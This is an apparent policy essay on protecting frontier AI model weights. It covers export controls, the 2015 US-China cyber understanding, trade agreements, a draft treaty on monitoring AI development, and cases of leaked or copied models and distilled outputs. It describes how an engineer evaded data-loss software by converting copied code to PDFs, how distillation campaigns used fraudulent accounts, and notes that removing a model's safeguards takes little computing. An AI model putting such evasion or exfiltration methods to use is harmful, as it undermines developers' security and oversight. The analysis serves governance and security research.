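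In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. Proving that he had exported the program would probably have been hard, since other people had posted it online and anyone who downloaded it could have sent it abroad.

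The rules also produced strange results. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export a textbook with encryption source code printed in it, but not a disk that held the same code. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of PGP's code and rebuilt the program from the pages. (Nobody will do this with a frontier model. A terabyte of weights, printed as letters and digits at 3,000 characters a page, would fill more than 600 million pages.)

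In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, let people publish encryption source code on the internet without a licence as long as they told the government where it was. It also made it much easier to sell encryption products abroad. American companies had complained for years that export rules kept them from selling products that their foreign rivals could sell freely.

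The comparison with encryption software is close for open-weight models. Once a file is on public servers in many countries, the government can punish the person who put it there but can't get the file back, and an export rule mostly burdens people who would obey it anyway. The comparison is weaker for unpublished weights. The American controls on encryption kept little from foreign programmers, who could write their own software from published mathematics, whereas very few organisations can train a frontier model, even when they know the general methods. A control on unpublished weights could therefore deny foreign rivals something valuable as long as the weights stay secret and nobody else catches up.

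Leaks don't fit neatly into either case. The American rules count technology or software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. If a thief posted a developer's secret weights, the thief might have broken export law, but people who then downloaded the file could argue that it was no longer controlled. The Chinese exclusion covers open release, academic papers "and other means", which leaves the same question open.

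### Whether weights are speech

The encryption dispute also produced an argument that publishers of weights could use in an American court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented and its source code. The government said he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

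In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence almost at will, without firm deadlines or proper court review, and American law is very suspicious of such power over what people may publish. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the court never decided the case. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

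The argument applies only partly to weights. The Bernstein majority stressed that people read and write source code, and said it was not ruling on all software. People don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks, so in this respect weights are more like object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. In 2001 a third appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld a judge's ban on posting a program for copying DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A government lawyer would make the same argument about a model that can write hacking tools.

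A publisher would have some good replies. Researchers release weights so that others can check their results, and some scientists study the weights themselves to find out how models work. The complaint about unlimited official power is also stronger than it was in Bernstein's case, because a letter that one company receives on a Friday, with 90 minutes to obey, has even fewer safeguards than the old licensing system. I have little confidence in my guess about how a court would weigh these arguments, but a flat ban on publishing weights would clearly face a serious challenge, and a licence requirement for selling them privately to a foreign company probably would not.

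The First Amendment helps a holder who wants to publish model weights, but it does not help a thief. It also does not help Chinese developers, whose freedom to publish depends on the ministry's automatic licences.

### Penalties for sending know-how abroad

None of the three controls on AI models has had much chance to produce a penalty. Developers never had to obey 4E091, Anthropic switched its models off, and China's licensing rules are not yet final. To punish a transfer of weights before now, prosecutors would have needed older, more general rules, such as those on sanctioned countries or foreign military intelligence.

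American authorities do punish people for exporting other things that are not goods, including drawings, data and manufacturing methods.

| Who | What moved | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee | Data from a military drone project, which he shared with Chinese and Iranian students and took to China | Four years in prison (2009) |
| Intevac, a Californian manufacturer | Controlled technology, released to a Russian employee in California, among others | $115,000 (2014) |
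| Honeywell | Engineering drawings of parts for military aircraft, sent to China and other countries | $13 million (2021) |
| 3D Systems, a maker of 3D printers | Design files and other technical data, sent to China and elsewhere | About $27 million in three settlements (2023) |

Roth and Honeywell broke the stricter rules on military technology, as did 3D Systems in part. A civilian AI model might therefore attract less severe treatment. The cases show that a transfer to a colleague or a student can lead to a penalty even if no goods cross a border, but they are little evidence of how often such transfers go unpunished. Honeywell reported its own violations. A company that does so has usually kept good records and wants to stay on good terms with the government, neither of which is true of someone who sells weights in secret.

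Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil fine for each violation is about $374,000 (in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a company illegally sells a machine for $10 million and makes a profit of $2 million, it can be fined up to $20 million. By Becker's formula, a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine is enough to cancel the gain.

Now suppose a developer illegally sells a copy of its weights for the same $10 million. It still has the original, and making the copy cost almost nothing, so nearly the whole price is profit, though the developer might lose some business if the buyer became a competitor. To deter the sale, the chance of paying the $20 million fine would have to be about one in two. The same fine deters the seller of a file much less than the seller of a machine, and the sale of a file is also harder to detect.

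Criminal penalties are heavier, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from exporting, which a large developer with customers abroad would probably fear more than any fine. An employee who plans to take weights to a foreign rival has more reason to fear prison, if investigators notice the copying before the employee leaves the country.

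## Agreements between states

A government can punish its own exporters, but to stop another state from copying weights it needs either that state's agreement or a credible threat. No two governments are publicly known to have promised not to steal each other's model weights. The closest precedent is a promise about trade secrets that the United States and China made in 2015.

### The understanding of September 2015

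During President Xi Jinping's state visit in 2015, the United States and China announced a promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The wording appears in the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015).

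A government that wanted a rival's model weights could get them without clearly breaking this promise. It could leave the theft to hackers and avoid learning about them. It could recruit an employee to carry the weights out on a disk, which is arguably not "cyber-enabled". Or it could steal the weights for its army instead of its companies.

President Obama called the promise a "common understanding" and said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain (transcript, The American Presidency Project). China had also publicly denied doing so (Los Angeles Times, 2015). Each government was therefore promising not to do something it said it had never done. This made the promise easy to give, but a government that had denied stealing would find it hard to announce that it had stopped.

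The two sides also set up a hotline and a twice-yearly dialogue between senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, a briefing for the US Congress, the dialogue would review the "timeliness and quality of responses" when one side asked the other for help with a cyber incident. The understanding did not assign anyone to check whether the thefts had ended, and it set no penalty if they continued.

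### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on whether China kept the promise is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 hacker groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. It found 262 network intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

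Those monthly figures must include ongoing intrusions from earlier months, because four months with 70 new intrusions each would exceed the total of 262. The fall of more than 90% could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often or that victims removed them sooner.

The figures for the last few months are probably too low as well. FireEye's investigators found that the median victim in 2015 took 146 days to discover an intruder, so about half of the break-ins from January 2016 might still have been undiscovered when the report came out in June. But late discovery can't explain the earlier part of the fall, which matters most and began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit, and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

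Some hacking of companies continued afterwards. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data on navigation software at an American technology company and compressed it, probably to send it out. Others entered the networks of four semiconductor companies, where FireEye saw no theft.

It is unclear whether any of this broke the promise. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. It also said that military and commercial espionage are hard to tell apart without knowing what the thief does with the data. Armies and businesses both use navigation software, for example. The theft of a frontier model would be at least as hard to classify.

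### Why the intrusions fell

In June 2016, security executives and government advisers thought that China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But the order of events suggests that the fall in espionage had causes other than the promise.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2013 | Investigators publicly trace years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit |
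| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new leadership group on internet security |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers for hacking companies |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions start to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions for serious hacking |
| August–September 2015 | The press reports that his administration is preparing sanctions against Chinese companies |
| 25 September 2015 | The two presidents announce the understanding |
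| 31 December 2015 | China regroups its army's hacking units under one new force |

The threat of sanctions may well have produced the understanding, but it came too late to have started the decline. The indictments fit the timing of the decline better. None of the five officers was within reach of an American court, so in Becker's terms their chance of punishment was close to zero. If the indictments worked, they probably did so by embarrassing the Chinese government or by making it expect something worse.

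Military reform would also explain the decline fairly well. Xi had been cracking down since 2012 on officials who used state resources for themselves, and some of the hacking may have been soldiers earning money on the side. FireEye expected his reforms to reduce such hacking. The army's main reorganisation came only at the end of 2015, when intrusions had been falling for 18 months, so the earlier anti-corruption campaign is the more plausible cause. If that campaign was the cause, intrusions would have fallen without American pressure.

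Another possibility is that the hackers got better at hiding. An analyst told The Cipher Brief that Chinese hackers often work through contractors, which makes the government's involvement hard to find, but this conceals who ordered a break-in more than the break-in itself. FireEye looked for a coordinated change in the groups' methods and found none. One group kept the same tools for two years, and another replaced some of its tools only after a public report had exposed them. This is decent evidence against concealment, though FireEye could not have observed a group that had hidden itself completely.

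Some hackers moved to other targets. A researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab told Reuters (2016) about a burst of new spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to Russian government offices. A promise made to one country can lead hackers to steal from others instead, including any that hold copies of the same model.

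The understanding probably did little to start the decline, but it may have helped keep the numbers low for a while. A firmer conclusion is hard to draw because there is only one series of figures and several possible causes occurred within two years of each other.

FireEye described the remaining hacking as "less voluminous but more focused". This suggests that a similar promise would protect model weights poorly. A state that gives up most of its intrusions will presumably keep the most valuable ones, and few commercial secrets are worth more than a frontier model.

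### Renewed accusations

In February 2018 the US intelligence agencies still judged Chinese hacking to be well below its level before the understanding. In March the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements for the president, concluded that China engaged in theft over computer networks, a finding that covered many years of conduct, including some before 2015. In November, however, the Trade Representative reported that the thefts were continuing, and Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the understanding.

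China denied the accusations, as it had in 2013, when a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed similar claims as "irresponsible and unprofessional". Such denials are hard to refute in public because, as FireEye explains, investigators attribute an attack by combining many small clues, such as the attackers' language settings and working hours, and never find a single conclusive piece of evidence.

The American government responded with indictments and tariffs, which it could have used without any agreement. But the 2015 promise gave other governments a standard to apply. Britain had obtained a similar promise from China, and the G20 group of large economies adopted nearly the same wording in November 2015. When the United States charged two more Chinese hackers in December 2018, Britain could accuse China of breaking its promise as well as stealing.

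### How trade agreements reach a copied file

Trade agreements began protecting secrets before states made promises about hacking. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, requires members to let companies stop others from acquiring their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must be secret, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its holder must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret.

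Unpublished weights would normally meet these conditions. A developer that left them on a poorly protected server might lose its claim, so under TRIPS a thief's duty not to take the weights depends partly on whether the holder guarded them. Published weights are not secret, so Article 39 does not protect them.

It is doubtful whether Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS Agreement covers spying by states. The article mainly requires governments to provide legal remedies at home. The law professor David Fidler argued in 2013 that WTO rules generally do not govern what a state does outside its own territory. On that reading, a Chinese agency that broke into a server in California would not breach them. No WTO panel has settled the question.

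A dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia is closer to the problem of copying. A pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, copied a Qatari company's sports channels and sold them to viewers. In June 2020 a WTO panel found that Saudi Arabia had breached TRIPS by failing to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ, despite evidence that people under Saudi jurisdiction ran it. Saudi Arabia argued that its national security was at stake. The panel accepted this argument for some of the measures but not for the failure to prosecute.

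Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. Qatar dropped the case in 2022, after the two countries had made peace. Evidence of copying is rarely stronger than it was in this case, because anyone could watch the stolen broadcasts. If a government ran a stolen model in a closed building, its accuser would have no similar evidence.

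The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, goes further than TRIPS. Its members must provide criminal penalties for the wilful theft of trade secrets, and the protection expressly covers theft by state-owned companies. Members can also bring disputes with one another before a panel. But the agreement does not bind China, whose intelligence services worry American developers much more than those of Mexico and Canada.

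### The Phase One agreement

China accepted similar duties in the Phase One trade agreement, signed with the United States on 15 January 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), the agreement's terms on trade secrets cover electronic intrusions and unauthorised disclosure, including by government officials. Under these terms, if the holder of a secret shows in court that the accused had an opportunity to obtain it and uses materially the same information, the accused has to prove that no theft took place.

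This rule suits model weights unusually well because two companies would not independently arrive at the same trillion numbers, whereas they might independently invent the same industrial process. However, the holder must first see the other company's file, and the rule would do little against distillation.

If one government accuses the other of breaking the agreement, the two have 90 days to settle the matter. After that, the accuser may take any proportionate action it chooses. There is no neutral panel, and a party that believes the other has acted in bad faith can only withdraw from the agreement. An accuser can therefore act on secret intelligence that it would never show to a judge, but the accused can easily dismiss the accusation as a pretext because no outsider has confirmed it.

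The agreement also contained promises that were much easier to check. China promised to buy extra American goods and services in 2020 and 2021. According to the Federal Register's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a US government notice, China fell more than $217 billion short of a total of over $535 billion. Customs and trade statistics showed the shortfall within months, but no comparable statistics exist for stolen secrets.

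The same notice opened an investigation on 24 October 2025 into China's "apparent failure to comply" with the agreement. It listed intellectual property among the areas of concern but described no theft of a trade secret, and it invited the public to send concrete examples. Companies may be reluctant to provide them, because they would have to admit that they had lost their secrets and might anger a government on which part of their business depends.

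Mondaq explains that American law already required the Trade Representative to monitor China's compliance and to decide on further action if it was unsatisfactory. The investigation began more than five years after the agreement took effect. Seven months later, in May 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported no finding and was still asking what the Trade Representative might do if there was one.

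The penalties also had little connection with the thefts. The United States had imposed tariffs of 7.5% to 25% on about $370 billion of Chinese imports after its 2018 findings, and most of them are still in effect. It rewarded China for signing Phase One by halving one set of tariffs from 15% to 7.5% and suspending another that it had planned. A tariff that stays in place whether or not the thefts continue gives a government little reason to stop them. Governments also have to weigh the protection of secrets against everything else they are negotiating. In November 2025 the two countries suspended several trade measures against each other for a year as part of a wider truce.

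### Source code and inspectors

Some trade agreements could conceivably make it harder to check how developers guard their weights, because they limit what a government may demand from foreign software companies. Under Article 19.16 of USMCA, a member may not require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using the software in its territory. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among twelve mostly Pacific countries, has a similar clause in Article 14.17.

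| | USMCA | CPTPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it protects | Source code of software and algorithms expressed in it | Source code of mass-market software only |
| Main exception | A regulator or court may demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure | Software used for critical infrastructure |

Weights are probably not source code, because training produces them and nobody writes them. USMCA protects algorithms only as expressed in source code, which would weaken a company's argument that weights are part of a protected algorithm. An inspector checking whether a thief could copy the weights would mostly ask for access lists, logs and a tour of the building, which the clauses don't cover. The inspector might also want to read the program that controls who can open the files. USMCA allows this in a specific inspection. Under CPTPP, it could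 depend on whether the program counts as mass-market software, which seems unlikely if it never leaves the developer's own servers.

Both clauses protect only companies from other member countries, so they do not stop the United States from inspecting its own developers. The European Union belongs to neither agreement. The clauses therefore pose little obstacle to officials who want to inspect developers, but a government that required all foreign developers to hand over their code before selling anything could expect a dispute.

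### Technology deals with the Gulf and Malaysia

The American technology deals of 2025 are mostly about chips. They matter for weights because a developer that runs its model in a data centre abroad has to store the weights there, at least while the model is running.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a partnership that includes a very large AI data centre in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirates promised "strong protections to prevent the diversion of U.S.-origin technology". The word "diversion" fits chips well but weights badly, because an inspector can count the chips in a rack and find that some have gone to the wrong buyer, whereas copying weights leaves the original file in place.

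In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised large exports of chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such reports could show that the chips are still in place, but they would protect model weights only if they also covered who can access the files.

In a trade agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised to cooperate with American export controls on sensitive technology and to keep its own companies from undermining them. The promise covers only what the United States itself controls. The Commerce Department had dropped its general control on model weights in May 2025, so the agreement requires little of Malaysia on weights. It would require more if Washington revived that control.

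An arrangement between two companies seems to have gone further. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the companies signed a security assurance agreement worked out with both governments. The text is not public, but press reports at the time said that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Microsoft was also considering keeping any weights it sent to the Emirates in a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre that few people could enter.

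The arrangement between Microsoft and G42 has advantages over a promise between governments. Microsoft would own or license the weights, run much of the equipment and have a strong interest in noticing a leak. Arbitrators can order a company to pay, and G42 has assets and needs American chips. But the arrangement binds G42, not the Emirati intelligence services, and no independent audit of it is publicly known.

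### What studies of many treaties found

The broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2022. They collected 224 earlier studies and statistically combined the 82 more rigorous ones. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects had mostly failed to achieve what their drafters intended, with the exception of treaties on trade and finance.

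Hoffman and colleagues also compared the treaties' designs and found that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed able to make the less successful kinds of treaty work better. This evidence suggests that the 2015 understanding had poor prospects, since it concerned security as much as trade and had no enforcement. Phase One looks better because it is a trade agreement that allows retaliation. But most research on trade agreements measures the flow of goods and money, so it provides little evidence on whether a trade secrets clause in such an agreement deters spies.

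Every study of this kind faces the problem that Downs and colleagues raised: governments tend to join treaties that they would keep anyway. Suppose that 60 of 100 governments would never steal weights, even without a ban. If 57 of those 60 sign a ban, along with 3 of the other 40, and no government changes its behaviour, the ban will look effective because 95% of signatories refrain from stealing weights, compared with 7.5% of non-signatories.

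Political scientists have debated whether formally accepting an international rule makes governments more likely to keep it, using the example of an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had formally accepted the rule mostly kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged governments to accept only when they were ready to comply, and that most of the apparent effect of acceptance disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them accepted, and still found an effect.

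That argument was possible because the Fund records which governments restrict payments. With stolen weights, nobody can count the breaches on either side, so even the misleading comparison of 95% with 7.5% would be impossible.

### What an AI treaty would require

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They concede that the political will for this does not exist today.

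Stopping the theft of weights is not the draft's purpose. Its articles on training, chips, research and inspections contain no general duty for member states to guard the weights of existing models. Some of its terms do protect them:

- inspectors at a training site may not take away data or storage devices;
- member states get no access to models that others trained, unless the owner agrees;
- the coalition's technical body has to maintain "robust security practices".

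The last of these matters because the technical body can require anyone training a model under monitoring to hand over checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), including the finished model. The body would therefore accumulate weights from many developers, and its own security would have to be at least as good as theirs.

Two other provisions are hard to reconcile with this. The technical body must pass all the information it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. If a checkpoint counts as information relevant to compliance, each country would get the other's models. The rule against access without the owner's consent is more specific and would probably take precedence, but the drafters should say so. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

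The second provision, on spying, lets members check on one another by "national technical means", a term that arms treaties have long used for satellites and similar devices. Members promise not to interfere with these means, which the draft defines to include cyber capabilities. A government caught inside a foreign developer's network could say it was looking for illegal training runs, and might even accuse the developer's government of interference for shutting it out. The draft requires members to act consistently with international law, but states disagree about how far that law restricts spying.

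The controls on chips would only partly limit what a thief could do with stolen weights. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model with some room to spare. A thief could run a stolen model of that size unmonitored, though not for many users at once. In the monitored facilities, inspectors would mainly look for forbidden training, and a stolen model that only answered questions might look like a permitted one.

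Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that developers have already published. Their draft agreement instead bans further training of such models that uses more than 10²³ operations. That limit would also apply to a stolen model, but a thief needs much less computing than that to remove a model's safeguards.

Other proposals focus more on protecting weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, under security that another country can verify, because monitoring how a model is used only works if it covers every copy. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware could enforce these limits on where weights are kept, which would give governments something to verify. Under either approach, governments would promise to guard their own weights instead of promising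 not to steal others', and inspectors could check whether they were doing so. But governments would have to let a rival examine the defences around their most valuable models, and what the rival learned could help it break in.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. This gives them a place to negotiate about weights, but does not by itself oblige either side to protect its own weights or to refrain from copying the other's. The wording of their 2015 agreement would be a weak starting point, because it covers only commercial theft and so excludes the uses that probably interest intelligence services most. A ban on copying for any purpose would cover those uses, which is why neither government is likely to accept one soon. They might find it easier to agree to help each other trace weights stolen by criminals, since neither gains if a gang obtains a model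 that can attack its banks.

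## Known cases of copying, and what followed

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Some weights have leaked, but from models that the developer had already shared with outsiders or built on a free model. Other known cases involve different secrets, such as chip designs and source code.

| Case | What someone copied | How it came to light | Who did it | Penalty | Copy recovered? |
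| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights of image models, with source code | The files appeared online | Unknown | None known | No |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights of four language models | A download link appeared on a message board | Unknown | None known | No |
| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | Compressed weights of an older language model | Someone posted the file on Hugging Face | A customer's employee, not publicly named | None known | No |
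| Google, 2022–23 | More than 2,000 pages on chips and data-centre software | Google noticed a later upload | Linwei Ding, an engineer | Just under a year in prison and about $214,000 | The FBI seized his devices, but other copies may exist |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Discussions of its technology | A newspaper reported it the next year | A private individual, in OpenAI's view | None known | Unknown |
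| xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI, 2025 | Source code and other secrets, according to xAI | xAI investigated former employees | Former employees, according to xAI | None; a judge dismissed the first complaint | Unclear |

### Leaks of weights

The NovelAI case looks most like an ordinary theft. The company sells AI-generated stories and images, and in October 2022 it said that someone had broken into its code repositories. People were soon sharing the weights of its image models through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. NovelAI had built the models on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already free, so the thief gained a specialised version of a public model. Hobbyists then blended the leaked weights into new models, which made the leak even harder to reverse.

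Meta's LLaMA was more valuable. In February 2023 Meta announced language models in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered them to researchers who applied and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later somebody on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the files. At two bytes per weight, the four models together take up about 235 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in a little over five hours.

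Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These requests could get particular pages removed, but BitTorrent has no central operator who can delete a file. The requests relied on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers that no person wrote. Within days of the leak, a programmer released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June, two American senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks. In July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

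Under Meta's licence, every recipient promised not to pass the files on, and a single breach was enough to defeat that restriction. To use invented figures, if 1,000 people receive the weights and each independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If the copies are identical, nobody can tell from the leaked file who broke the promise.

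The French developer Mistral had a similar leak on a smaller scale. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that may have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch suggested, apparently as a joke, that the user might credit the company, and Mistral did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the file.

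Neither Meta nor Mistral had much reason to pursue anyone over the leaks. Meta wanted researchers to use its models and soon gave away a better one, and Mistral had newer models to sell. A developer that lost its best unreleased model would probably react very differently, so these cases are weak evidence of how hard it would try to punish a thief. They do show that a developer could do little about the copies even when it knew about the leak almost immediately.

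### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The most important criminal case concerns the systems used to train models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, after which Google needed no export licence to show him controlled technology.

Ding began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the Justice Department. He copied text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes prosecutors as saying that this evaded Google's software for preventing data leaks. This method would be much harder to use on weights. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is more than 160,000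 times as large.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming the chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While he was in China, an intern scanned his badge at Google so that he seemed to be in the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

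Google noticed the copying only in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, when Ding uploaded more files. It might never have known if he had left without that last upload. Ding gave Google's investigators an innocent explanation and resigned on 26 December. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* reports that Google then investigated further and found out about the badge. FBI agents searched his home in January 2024 and found the earlier files in his personal accounts.

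Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, according to the Justice Department, they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

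On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Timing seems to have mattered, because the judge looked at Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023, when he took the files, and some of the strongest evidence about the government came later. In late 2023, for example, Ding applied to a state programme for attracting talent and said he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard.

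On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Each of the seven remaining counts carried up to ten years in prison. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

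The sentence was nevertheless above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). That range is the lowest in the federal sentencing guidelines, and for theft the range rises mainly with the victim's loss, so the court probably attributed little loss to Google. Prosecutors could face the same difficulty in a case about weights, because they would have to put a value on what a developer loses when it still has the original, though they could point to the cost of training the model.

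The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had bought a stake in Zhisuan, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. According to Global Times' *China urges US to lift sanctions on five Chinese firms*, the legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

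The State Department did not have to prove its case to a jury, and it could act against companies that American courts could not easily try. Sanctions may not hurt a small start-up with no business in the United States. They probably matter more to an investor who wants to put money into many companies, and a thief who hopes to found a company needs investors.

### A lawsuit between developers

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI's employees to learn xAI's secrets and that one engineer had copied source code before leaving. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and called the suit part of a harassment campaign by Musk. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it described what former employees had allegedly done but not enough misconduct by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file an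 amended complaint.

xAI had more success at first against an individual. In a separate suit over confidential files, the same judge temporarily barred a former engineer from working on generative AI for a competitor while xAI made sure that its material was gone. An order of this kind doesn't depend on finding every copy, because it limits what the person may do in the meantime. It works only on someone who has to obey the court.

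Ding and the parties to xAI's suits were all within reach of American courts. Even so, it was easier to establish what an individual had copied than to connect the copying to an organisation that might benefit, which was the Chinese government in Ding's case and OpenAI in xAI's. If a developer's employee copied weights for a foreign intelligence service, prosecutors might well convict the employee and still fail to prove the service's involvement.

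### Distillation, which leaves the weights in place

A developer that guards its weights perfectly can still lose much of what makes them valuable if a rival distils the model. A ban on copying weights wouldn't cover distillation.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to Congress, according to Večernji list's *Veliki propust SAD-a*, a Croatian report based on the *Financial Times*.

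| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What Anthropic says about the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Sought reasoning, and grades for other answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Sought coding, data analysis and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Sought coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Used almost 25,000 fake accounts |

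The first three campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts, hundreds of which sent variations of the same prompt, shared payment methods or showed synchronised activity. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes better training material than the answer alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

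Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers therefore used resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns "with high confidence", partly because technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this evidence because Anthropic's post only summarises it and does not include the underlying logs.

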